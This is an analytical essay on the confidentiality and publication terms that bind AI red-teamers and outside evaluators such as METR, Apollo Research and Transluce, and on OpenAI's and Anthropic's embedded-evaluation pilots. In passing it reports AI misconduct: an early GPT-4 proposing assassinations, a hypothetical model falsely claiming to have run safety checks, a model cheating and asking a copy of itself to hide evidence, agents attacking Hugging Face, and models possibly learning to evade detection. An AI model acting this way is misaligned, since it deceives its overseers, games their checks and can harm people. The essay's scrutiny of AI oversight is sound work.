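In 2023 OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts it could call on to test its models. It wanted chemists and lawyers as well as computer scientists, and paid them for each project. In its call for applications, OpenAI (2023) said that red teaming projects often involve an NDA or remain confidential indefinitely. Elsewhere on the same page, it said that members do all their work for the network under an NDA.

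On the same page, OpenAI promises that membership "won't restrict you from publishing your research". The two statements are consistent only if a member's own research is separate from the work for OpenAI. On that reading, a chemist can keep publishing about catalysts, but the promise doesn't cover what she learns during a project, such as that an unreleased model gives good instructions for making a nerve agent. Most experts would accept having to keep the instructions themselves secret. The restriction is harder to accept when she wants to write a general paper on whether AI helps amateur chemists, because she can't easily forget what she has seen, and readers won't know what shaped her view.

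An indefinite confidentiality duty looks odd for so little work. OpenAI told applicants that they might work as few as five hours in a year, yet they could take on an obligation that might outlast the model, the programme and their own career in the field.

OpenAI defends secrecy on the grounds that red-teaming produces information that could cause harm. Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives the example of an unfamiliar jailbreak, which could help malicious users if it became known. This is a good reason to withhold the method, but it hardly justifies withholding a tester's verdict, such as an opinion that the safeguards were not ready, because that would not help anyone attack the model.

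Some red-teamers have spoken openly after a release. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, tested GPT-4 before its launch. In the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* (2023), published the month after the launch, he described using the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. OpenAI evidently did not keep every finding permanently secret, and it noted in its call for applications that it had published many red-team results itself. White's interview does not show how OpenAI would have responded if he had wanted to speak a month before the launch, when the warning could still have affected it.

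### The removal of Nathan Labenz

Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its launch, tried to raise an alarm at the time with OpenAI's board rather than the press. His is the best-known case of a tester losing access after bypassing the people running the test. The details come from his own account, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, published in November 2023, days after the board dismissed Altman as chief executive.

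Labenz's company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer and in August 2022 received a private preview of the model that became GPT-4. He was so struck by it that he asked to join the safety review. By his account, he then tested the model for two months, 80 hours a week, without pay. OpenAI had trained the first version only to be helpful, and it would assist with almost anything. When he played an extremist who wanted to slow AI down, it proposed assassinating leaders in the field and named them. A later version that OpenAI expected to refuse unsafe requests still answered a plain question about how to kill as many people as possible.

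Labenz did not want to stop the release. He told OpenAI that GPT-4 would do more good than harm, but that the company did not have it under control and its successor might be too dangerous to launch. When he asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for releasing the model, the staff would not say.

Labenz then consulted a few friends in AI safety research, and they suggested going to OpenAI's board, which would keep the matter inside the chain of command. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Meanwhile, another red-teamer he had asked for advice told OpenAI's staff about their conversation. On a video call, the staff told Labenz they had heard he was "talking to people outside of OpenAI" and were removing him from the red team. When the board member looked into it, the staff told her that he was not to be trusted, and she told Labenz that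 she would pursue the matter internally.

This account is Labenz's, and OpenAI's side is known only from what he says its staff told him and the board member. He repeated the story in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, but this adds little proof because the source is the same. He had no obvious grudge, though. In the essay, he praises OpenAI's later safety work at some length and says the company had earned a lot of his trust.

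Even if every detail is right, it is unclear why OpenAI removed the tester. He had spoken to a board member, but he had also discussed an unreleased model with friends outside the company. An ordinary secrecy clause forbids such discussions with friends. It would be strange to read one as forbidding contact with a board member, because the board governed OpenAI and its members were not outsiders. The staff's reported words also fit the conversations with friends better, and the staff may have learned of those conversations first. The case therefore does not prove that OpenAI punished a tester for contacting its board.

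There is good reason to think that the red team had no dependable way to raise concerns with the board. Nobody had told Labenz whom to approach if the staff's answers did not satisfy him, so he had to ask around, which got him into trouble. The board member then heard about his reliability from the same staff whose work he had questioned. A named contact on the board, and a sentence in the agreement permitting testers to approach that person, would have solved most of these problems.

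We cannot infer from this case how often testers are removed, how OpenAI would treat a tester in Labenz's position today, or whether his removal made GPT-4 more dangerous. OpenAI released ChatGPT, with a weaker model, before GPT-4, and Labenz took this as a sign of caution. He found ChatGPT's safeguards much better than those he had tested.

Labenz afterwards considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress but decided against it, and he said nothing in public for about a year. He says he did not want to advertise criminal uses of the model and worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. During that year, he says, one of his original test prompts, which told the model to trick a target as a hacker would, worked on every version of GPT-4. He thinks OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost. Once the model became public in March 2023, he could have shown the fault to anyone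 with a subscription, but he kept quiet about it until a week when people were already talking about OpenAI.

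## Contracts with outside evaluation organisations

Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research exist partly to publish their findings, so their contracts need to specify when they can. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. The excerpts allow evaluators to publish their research, but usually only after OpenAI has approved the text.

### OpenAI's published clauses

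The three passages that OpenAI calls "illustrative excerpts from our agreements" probably come from at least two contracts. Two passages concern a "Supplier" that performs services for OpenAI. The other concerns a "Researcher", uses different names for confidential material and for OpenAI's models, and is more lenient. An evaluator that signed the supplier contract may not be able to rely on the researcher contract, so readers who treat the passages as one agreement will probably overestimate the evaluator's rights.

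Under the supplier contract, anything an evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products or research through its work is confidential. So is the evaluator's own "Work Product", which presumably means its results, notes and drafts. An evaluator could therefore write its own test, run it with its own software and still have to keep the score "in strict confidence".

The terms of the agreement are also confidential. Readers of an evaluation will want to know whether the company could have blocked it, but an evaluator would need permission to tell them. The duty of confidentiality does not cover what OpenAI itself has made public, so evaluators can discuss the passages OpenAI has published without permission, but not the rest of the contract.

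In return, evaluators may use their work product for research, academic publication or education if the use is not commercial, if it discloses no confidential information without advance written permission, and if OpenAI approves the text in writing. The ban on commercial use hardly affects METR, which is a non-profit, but it could stop a security firm from showing its findings to paying clients. The passage sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and lists no acceptable reasons for refusing. Unless another part of the contract sets a deadline, OpenAI can hold up a report by not replying.

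The supplier contract also makes the outputs of "Non-Public Models" confidential, along with any work product an evaluator creates using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date, so a result could stop being confidential on launch day. But the definition includes "versions and snapshots", and a developer never releases most of its checkpoints, so results from those checkpoints would remain confidential.

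Only one of the three passages, the one about researchers, contains a time limit. Each piece of information stops being confidential two years after it is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method could easily qualify, but it is much less clear that the rate at which a model lies to its users would.

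The researcher contract also allows non-commercial publication of results without approval if they come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Another exception covers information that an organisation develops independently, provided the people who develop it have had no access to OpenAI's confidential material. A small organisation may be unable to use this exception if everyone who could repeat a test has already seen the checkpoint.

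A researcher may disclose what a law or court order requires, but must first try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment or a protective order (a court's restriction on who may see the material), and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The exception does not cover voluntary disclosures. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. Under the exception's wording, a witness who accepts an invitation to testify could not use confidential material, though one answering a subpoena probably could. The supplier passages contain no such exception, but a private contract would not excuse anyone from obeying a court.

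### An invented case: deception in a checkpoint

Suppose a non-profit evaluator receives a checkpoint of a new OpenAI model on 1 February 2027. On 10 February, the evaluator finds that the model falsely claimed to have run safety checks in 30 of 200 programming tasks. OpenAI plans to release the model on 1 March and has not approved any publication.

| What OpenAI does | Supplier contract | Researcher contract |
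|---|---|---|
| Releases the same checkpoint on 1 March 2027 | The evaluator still needs written approval for its report | The evaluator may publish from 1 March without approval |
| Releases a retrained version on 1 March 2027 | The February result stays confidential, with no end date | The February result stays confidential until February 2029, or longer if it is a trade secret |
| Shelves the model | The February result stays confidential, with no end date | The February result stays confidential until February 2029, or longer if it is a trade secret |

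Even if OpenAI releases the checkpoint that an evaluator tested, the supplier contract still requires approval to publish the evaluator's report, because the report is work product whichever model it describes. The evaluator may be able to avoid this requirement by repeating the test on the public model.

The evaluator has to rely on OpenAI to learn which checkpoint was released, which can be confusing even when everyone acts in good faith. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, METR says it received a checkpoint on 7 November 2025 and learned four days later that it was the final one. The next day METR heard that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun the tests.

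Now suppose that OpenAI retrains the model before release, and the evaluator tests the public version in March and finds skipped checks in 6 of 200 tasks. It is allowed to publish the 6 but not the earlier 30, so outside readers don't learn that the rate fell by four-fifths and have no reason to ask why. The fall might mean that the training worked, or that the model had learned to hide its lies. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

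If OpenAI shelves the model, the evaluator has no public version to retest and can publish nothing about the model before February 2029 without permission. The rate at which the model lies seems unlikely to qualify as a trade secret, since a competitor could do little with it. But OpenAI might argue that the shelved model's existence is a trade secret, and the evaluator would struggle to report the rate without revealing that the model exists.

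If OpenAI stops using the model altogether, secrecy deprives other researchers of a useful lesson but puts nobody in danger. Secrecy is more harmful if OpenAI's staff keep using the model internally, or if the company builds its next model with the same training methods, because the risk would then continue and the evaluator could warn only OpenAI.

OpenAI could give permission, and it has approved results from unreleased checkpoints before. The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes an early checkpoint's attempts at two long programming projects, all of which failed. That request was easy to grant, and a request to describe deception in a model that OpenAI had quietly dropped would be a better test of the arrangement.

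### How OpenAI has used its right of approval

METR attaches a "note on independence" to its reports, and these notes are the best public evidence of how OpenAI handles drafts. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 before METR published it in August 2025. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR removed details of its "assurance checklist", which asks a developer about the model and its training, as well as some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone.

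That is probably true, but the missing reasoning extracts were a real loss to readers. Such extracts are often the best evidence of whether a model meant to deceive, and without them other researchers cannot check METR's interpretation. OpenAI does not object to all extracts. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR printed a passage from a simulated emergency in which the model could cancel a rescue and let an executive die. The model considered its options in broken, worrying language before deciding not to cancel the rescue.

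Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR remained dissatisfied on one urgent point, its request for clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model seriously dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them.

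METR's draft report criticised OpenAI's answer to one question as inadequate and, in discussing it, mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version that METR had seen. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference to these differences because it considers pre-release drafts confidential. METR agreed and disclosed the change in a footnote, calling it a material edit. The criticism stayed in the report, but readers cannot tell what OpenAI changed on that question between the two versions.

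OpenAI had also limited the review before it began. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. Such limits can keep a conclusion out of a report without redaction, because the evaluator never gets to investigate the question.

Confidential evidence can also affect a conclusion that METR is free to publish. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes about half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR judged that the figure for OpenAI's models would probably stay below 20 hours for the next six months, which it considered too low for the catastrophes it was studying. METR made its main assumption about OpenAI's unreleased models before the company told it anything,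 but confidential information then made it more certain. Readers are told that this information exists, but they have to trust METR that it supports the 20-hour estimate.

METR is most candid about its contract in the note on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR had an "informal understanding" that the team would check for confidential material and not judge conclusions about risk, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had used nearly the same words about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier.

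The Sol report's unflattering findings support METR's account. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the report mentioned incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A communications team trying to protect OpenAI's image would have cut these findings first. However, the text OpenAI approved included METR's statement that OpenAI had not changed METR's conclusions. METR had also concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, so OpenAI had less reason to use its veto than if METR had found the model too dangerous to release.

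An informal understanding depends on people who may leave or change their minds. METR's description also does not mention OpenAI's review for factual accuracy, and the written contract would favour OpenAI in a dispute over that review.

METR's contract may be closer to the researcher wording than to the supplier wording, because METR takes no payment for this work and, according to the Sol note, can freely publish anything that depended only on information that is now public. This is a guess, since METR has published only its description of the terms.

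Evaluators also restrict what their own staff can say. Under the confidentiality policy that METR (2026) described in February, staff should not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They should avoid remarks such as "no lab has anything close to this", except in official communications, and METR warns that even denying that they have access to a model can reveal information. Staff refer to unreleased models by animal code names. These precautions are sensible for an organisation that several rival developers trust with confidential information, but they also prevent some of the best-informed people in the field from talking casually about what worries them.

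### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

METR drafts the summaries that appear in Anthropic's system cards, Anthropic may edit them, and METR signs off the final text. METR (2026) described this procedure for Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, and its notes on Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) use the same words. METR can therefore refuse to approve a summary it disagrees with. But the notes do not limit Anthropic's edits to confidential material, and readers see only the version that both sides accepted.

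The procedure can also delay a summary until it is out of date. METR's observations about Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026 but became public on 9 November. By then METR had seen much more internal information, and it referred readers to a newer assessment.

Anthropic gives METR more freedom in reviewing its risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. It publishes these reports with redactions but lets reviewers see an unredacted copy. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it removed text that would help people misuse AI, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. It also promised to ask reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. The passages OpenAI has published contain nothing similar. A reviewer who has read both copies can warn the public if the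 redactions hide a weak argument.

METR saw both versions of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and obtained further evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. Such access is useful only if the reviewer can also criticise what it reads. METR did so in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report arguing that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the risk, and the company's summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a "no".

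METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, a serious criticism that Anthropic did not block.

METR also published two versions of that review, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommended the first. Publishing a review of the original report protects a reviewer in a way that a right to publish alone does not. If a company fixes its report after reading the criticism and the reviewer describes only the corrected version, the public never learns how weak the original was. OpenAI prevented this kind of disclosure when it had METR remove its comparison with the earlier gpt-oss draft.

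METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was published in November 2026. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. In return, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR carried out the review alongside another assessment, for which it had much deeper access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from that assessment.

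These reviews are good evidence that an evaluator can criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public and keep working with the company. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if an evaluator found something alarming, because METR accepted in both the February and August cases that the risk of catastrophe was low.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is known about the other large developers. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies it has worked with on trial risk assessments, but the terms of its agreements with them do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are as good as Anthropic's or worse than OpenAI's.

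In 2025 xAI, which then developed the Grok chatbot, told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model covered by the survey, so there was no outside evaluator to bind with confidentiality terms. METR's later *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI among the companies that provide METR with model access and free use, but does not mention any publication terms.

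Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, gave the institute what appeared to be the most generous answer. It selected four publication arrangements, including a commitment to reproduce an evaluator's report without redactions. But it also selected one that allowed redactions, and it declined to name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them which arrangement applied.

An evaluator can avoid these contracts by testing a model without the developer's help. METR puts the label "No company involvement" on its reports on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and it needed no company's approval to publish them. But it could test those models only after their release. To test an unreleased model, an evaluator has to accept the developer's terms.

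### Government institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, both government bodies, test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the two bodies found but does not reproduce the agreements or explain who decides what they may publish.

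OpenAI gave the British and American institutes access that few private evaluators get. The British institute worked with prototypes of the safeguards against biological misuse and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. The British institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The American institute found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of being told.

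This suggests that the arrangement works well for repairing products. It is weaker evidence about independence, because the public got this account from OpenAI after the repairs, and OpenAI also relayed the British institute's opinion that the safeguards had become much stronger. The institute may be free to publish a harsher opinion, but without seeing the agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether it would need OpenAI's consent.

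The Freedom of Information Act applies to CAISI's records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a company would describe most results from an unreleased model in those terms. The wider American arrangements are also hard to examine. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework and that organisations on the left and the right had asked for its release.

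The same article reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. It does not suggest that Anthropic objected to the institute's publication terms. But as long as testing is voluntary, a developer that did object could withhold its next model. An institute that insisted on a right to publish everything might therefore have less to test, and its staff would know this when they negotiated.

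## Evaluators inside the companies and control over what they publish

An evaluator working inside a company can learn far more than one that tests a checkpoint from outside, so its report poses a greater risk to the company. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to admit such evaluators and let them publish independently. The agreements that followed leave evaluators fairly free to state their conclusions but much less free to publish the evidence.

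### The parts of editorial independence

Editorial independence means that the evaluator, not the company under evaluation, decides what goes into the report. A company can grant only some of this independence.

An evaluator needs to choose its own question, because a company that chooses it can steer the inquiry away from a problem without editing the report. The evaluator also needs access to the evidence required to answer the question. It needs to word its own conclusions and publish the evidence for them, so that readers don't have to take them on trust. Control over timing matters because a warning is less useful once the company has released the model. The evaluator also needs the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research calls meta-transparency.

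A company might invite an evaluator to study how a new model treats customers, and promise not to edit the report, while the same model is writing most of the code for its successor. The evaluator could then publish an honest, unedited report without informing the public about the more serious risk. With meta-transparency, it could at least add that it had asked to study the coding work and that the company had refused. Readers would then see how little the good result covered, but they would still have no findings about the coding work.

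### The September pledges and the October talks

AI agents belonging to OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his promise after details of the attack shook the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). At the end of September, Apollo Research argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

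The September pledges concerned both publication and access. Amodei used the phrase "without editorial control" about the publication of key findings. OpenAI answered days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Altman had also promised, on 12 September, that evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. A company could keep one promise and break the other, for instance by letting evaluators write freely but giving them little access. Amodei's wording also leaves room for disagreement, because a company could publish every key finding but remove all the evidence for it.

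Both companies also cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it, this pledge is a much looser commitment than giving evaluators employee-like access.

On 22 September, OpenAI set out its own view in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the document names four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. Assessors should be able to challenge OpenAI's assumptions and reach their own conclusions, but developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. OpenAI's version of editorial independence therefore left the company a say over what evidence assessors publish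 and when.

The document relies on safety claims, which are specific statements about a model's safety that evidence can test, such as "This model will not help an amateur grow a dangerous virus." A safety case combines these claims into an argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, and it must state its assumptions, its uncertainties and the remaining risk. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence holds up, whether its staff kept to the conditions in the case, and whether its training methods reward deception. The weakness of this approach is that the company writes the safety case, so the assessor starts from what the company chose to argue.

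Reuters reported on the private negotiations on 13 October. Its sources said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work, and preventing anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The sources were anonymous and the talks were changing quickly, so the report is better evidence of what the companies wanted in October than of the terms they finally agreed. Those terms evidently do not bar a whole organisation from working with more than one developer, because METR now has agreements with both companies.

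The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who has spent months reading a company's training records will still remember them in their next job. Evaluators can reduce the risk themselves. METR, for example, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. An observer from the company would offer more protection, but an engineer might be less willing to admit a mistake to an evaluator while a colleague takes notes.

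Another person who knew of past dealings with the companies described a harder problem to Reuters, which is that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training is valuable to competitors, but it may also be the best explanation of why the model lies. No confidentiality policy can keep the training method secret and still disclose that explanation, so somebody has to decide whether to make the information public.

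### What OpenAI's pilots examine

OpenAI announced its four pilots on 16 November. They differ a great deal in how much choice they leave to the evaluator.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo sends a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will look for "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. Apollo wants to know whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens while OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

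OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), turns the same four questions into claims, such as that training did not encourage subversion and that strong tests do not provoke it. This wording could affect how readers interpret the results. If Apollo sees too little to find anything, its questions remain unanswered, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the lack of evidence against OpenAI's claims for confirmation of them.

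METR's first assessment concerns misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR may set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more, which gives it more freedom than an evaluator that must answer a fixed list of questions. The largest run is a sensible place to look, but METR must stay within that run and the agreed access, so it could not follow a problem into a smaller run that OpenAI had left out. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

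Transluce is examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests on the models it receives. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they produce answers. Its work is the least like an independent review, because it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, which seems fair. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI, which suggests it isn't desperate for the company's money. But a contractor can do valuable work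 finding and repairing faults for a client without telling the public how serious they were.

### Talking to employees

People who built a system can tell an evaluator where to look and share things that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's terms let Apollo hear from employees but restrict how it may use what they say.

Apollo may not publish information from a conversation with an employee unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

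Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that, for two weeks, a training run gave higher scores to a model that concealed failed tests. Apollo searches the training records. If it finds the pattern, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction, without relying on the engineer. If the records are incomplete, it asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the story, Apollo can use it. If OpenAI declines, readers would learn that Apollo had heard something relevant to its conclusion that it was not allowed to tell them.

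There is a good case for this rule, because the engineer may have misremembered or seen only part of the run, and OpenAI should not have a lunchtime remark published as a finding. But the rule also lets OpenAI confirm or withhold testimony against itself. Apollo's right to report a refusal reduces this risk, because OpenAI would look bad if it refused often. That right gives less protection against a vague attestation, such as a statement that some reward settings "varied during the run", which would be true but tell readers almost nothing.

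The engineer also has to be someone OpenAI has approved. According to NPR, if an employee outside the approved group contacts the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That would presumably reveal who had come forward, and an employee who believes a manager has hidden a serious problem would probably mind. OpenAI described to NPR two measures that help evaluators who already know whom to ask: they can request to speak to people not yet on the list, and the company has a process for turning informal information into official statements.

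### Redaction and unreleased models

Apollo plans two public reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protects Apollo better than the older supplier contract, under which the whole text needed OpenAI's approval.

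The protection will be hardest to apply when a finding is both unfavourable and confidential. If Apollo discovered that a particular reward had trained a model to deceive its supervisors, the proof would probably include the design of the reward. OpenAI could object in good faith to publishing that design. The report might then be published without the proof, and OpenAI's defenders could call the accusation unsupported.

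The word "request" suggests that the evaluator could refuse, but OpenAI told NPR that assessors may publish after it has redacted confidential information, which sounds as if they could not. Under Transluce's terms, Transluce first raises a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can approach the committee directly if necessary. The terms provide no arbitrator outside OpenAI and its foundation.

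This is still a considerable improvement for anyone with bad news to report. Labenz had to ask friends how to reach a board member, and lost his place on the red team. Transluce has a written right to contact the committee, which has authority over OpenAI and will receive the full, unredacted findings even if the public does not. But if the committee reads them and does nothing, outsiders may never learn what they were.

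Transluce otherwise has editorial control over its report, except that it may not publish results on internal-only models. It will study at least one such model and has permission to read the model's full reasoning. The restriction is awkward because Transluce is judging the quality of OpenAI's tests. If a test caught most deception in a released model but missed nearly all of it in a more capable internal one, Transluce could publish the first result but would have to send the second to the committee. It may say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions, so readers might get a warning, but they would have to guess the reason for it.

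Apollo's second report is supposed to cover internal deployment. A ban as broad as Transluce's would rule out most of that report, so Apollo's terms are presumably somewhat different.

### Delays and conflicts of interest

OpenAI's rules for the pilots include "responsible disclosure periods", which require some time to pass before publication. The value of this delay depends on the finding. If Apollo discovered a way for a model to disable its own monitoring, publishing at once could help someone use the method, and OpenAI would need time to fix the flaw. If the finding were instead that last year's training rewarded deception, OpenAI would have nothing urgent to fix, and the delay would mainly give the company time to prepare its response, or to release a newer model and call the finding outdated.

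An evaluator could reduce this problem by immediately publishing a short warning, specific enough to be useful, and releasing the technical details later. A warning such as "We have found a serious problem in a model that OpenAI is using internally" would at least allow journalists and lawmakers to ask questions, though it might still disclose too much under terms like Transluce's.

OpenAI's rules also provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period normally stops people from moving straight between two jobs when one could bias their work in the other. It makes sense here, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired by OpenAI soon has a reason to be lenient. The companies are also concerned about rivals, and a restriction on working for a competitor would instead protect their secrets. But few people have the skills for this work, and if each must wait between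 assignments, the public will have fewer evaluators who can compare how two companies handle the same risk.

OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. That list does not include past criticism of OpenAI, although a company could stretch "conflict of interest" to cover a well-known critic. If that happened, Transluce would have good reason to say so in its report.

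### The dispute over Altman's promise

Most critics of the pilots object more strongly to the limits on evaluators' access than to the publication terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx found it strange to call this employee-like access. Her objection seems fair, because an ordinary employee doesn't see everything either but can ask a colleague a question without first getting the colleague approved.

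Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access instead of being "hired to do a specific job". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He thought Altman had promised too much and the company was now quietly retreating.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for judging current safety claims. Starting with a small trial is sensible, since a serious leak could end such programmes at every company. But Altman promised employee-like access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable.

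Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilots, because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but should also say plainly that the pilots do not keep Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning the promise. OpenAI may be right about the accord, but that would be more because the accord requires little than because the evaluators have much access.

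The dispute grew sharper in December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

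Meinke's description is hard to reconcile with a plan to study training, testing and internal use. A possible explanation is that the plan has two stages, and OpenAI's detailed promises of access concern the first. OpenAI offered selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, and researchers who could explain them. Apollo might still get wider access for its second report. Without it, Apollo will have little basis for judging three of the four claims and should refuse to judge them.

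The complaint is also the best evidence so far that meta-transparency works. Apollo criticised its host publicly in the middle of a project and still plans to publish its reports, but the criticism did not by itself open more records. If OpenAI ignores the complaint, readers will know why Apollo's conclusions are weak, which is better than false reassurance but much worse than a proper investigation.

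OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, which would give OpenAI a chance to answer its critics. The two organizations have not settled the details.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR researchers as they would with colleagues. This contrasts with Apollo's position at OpenAI, where an unexpected conversation requires a call to the company.

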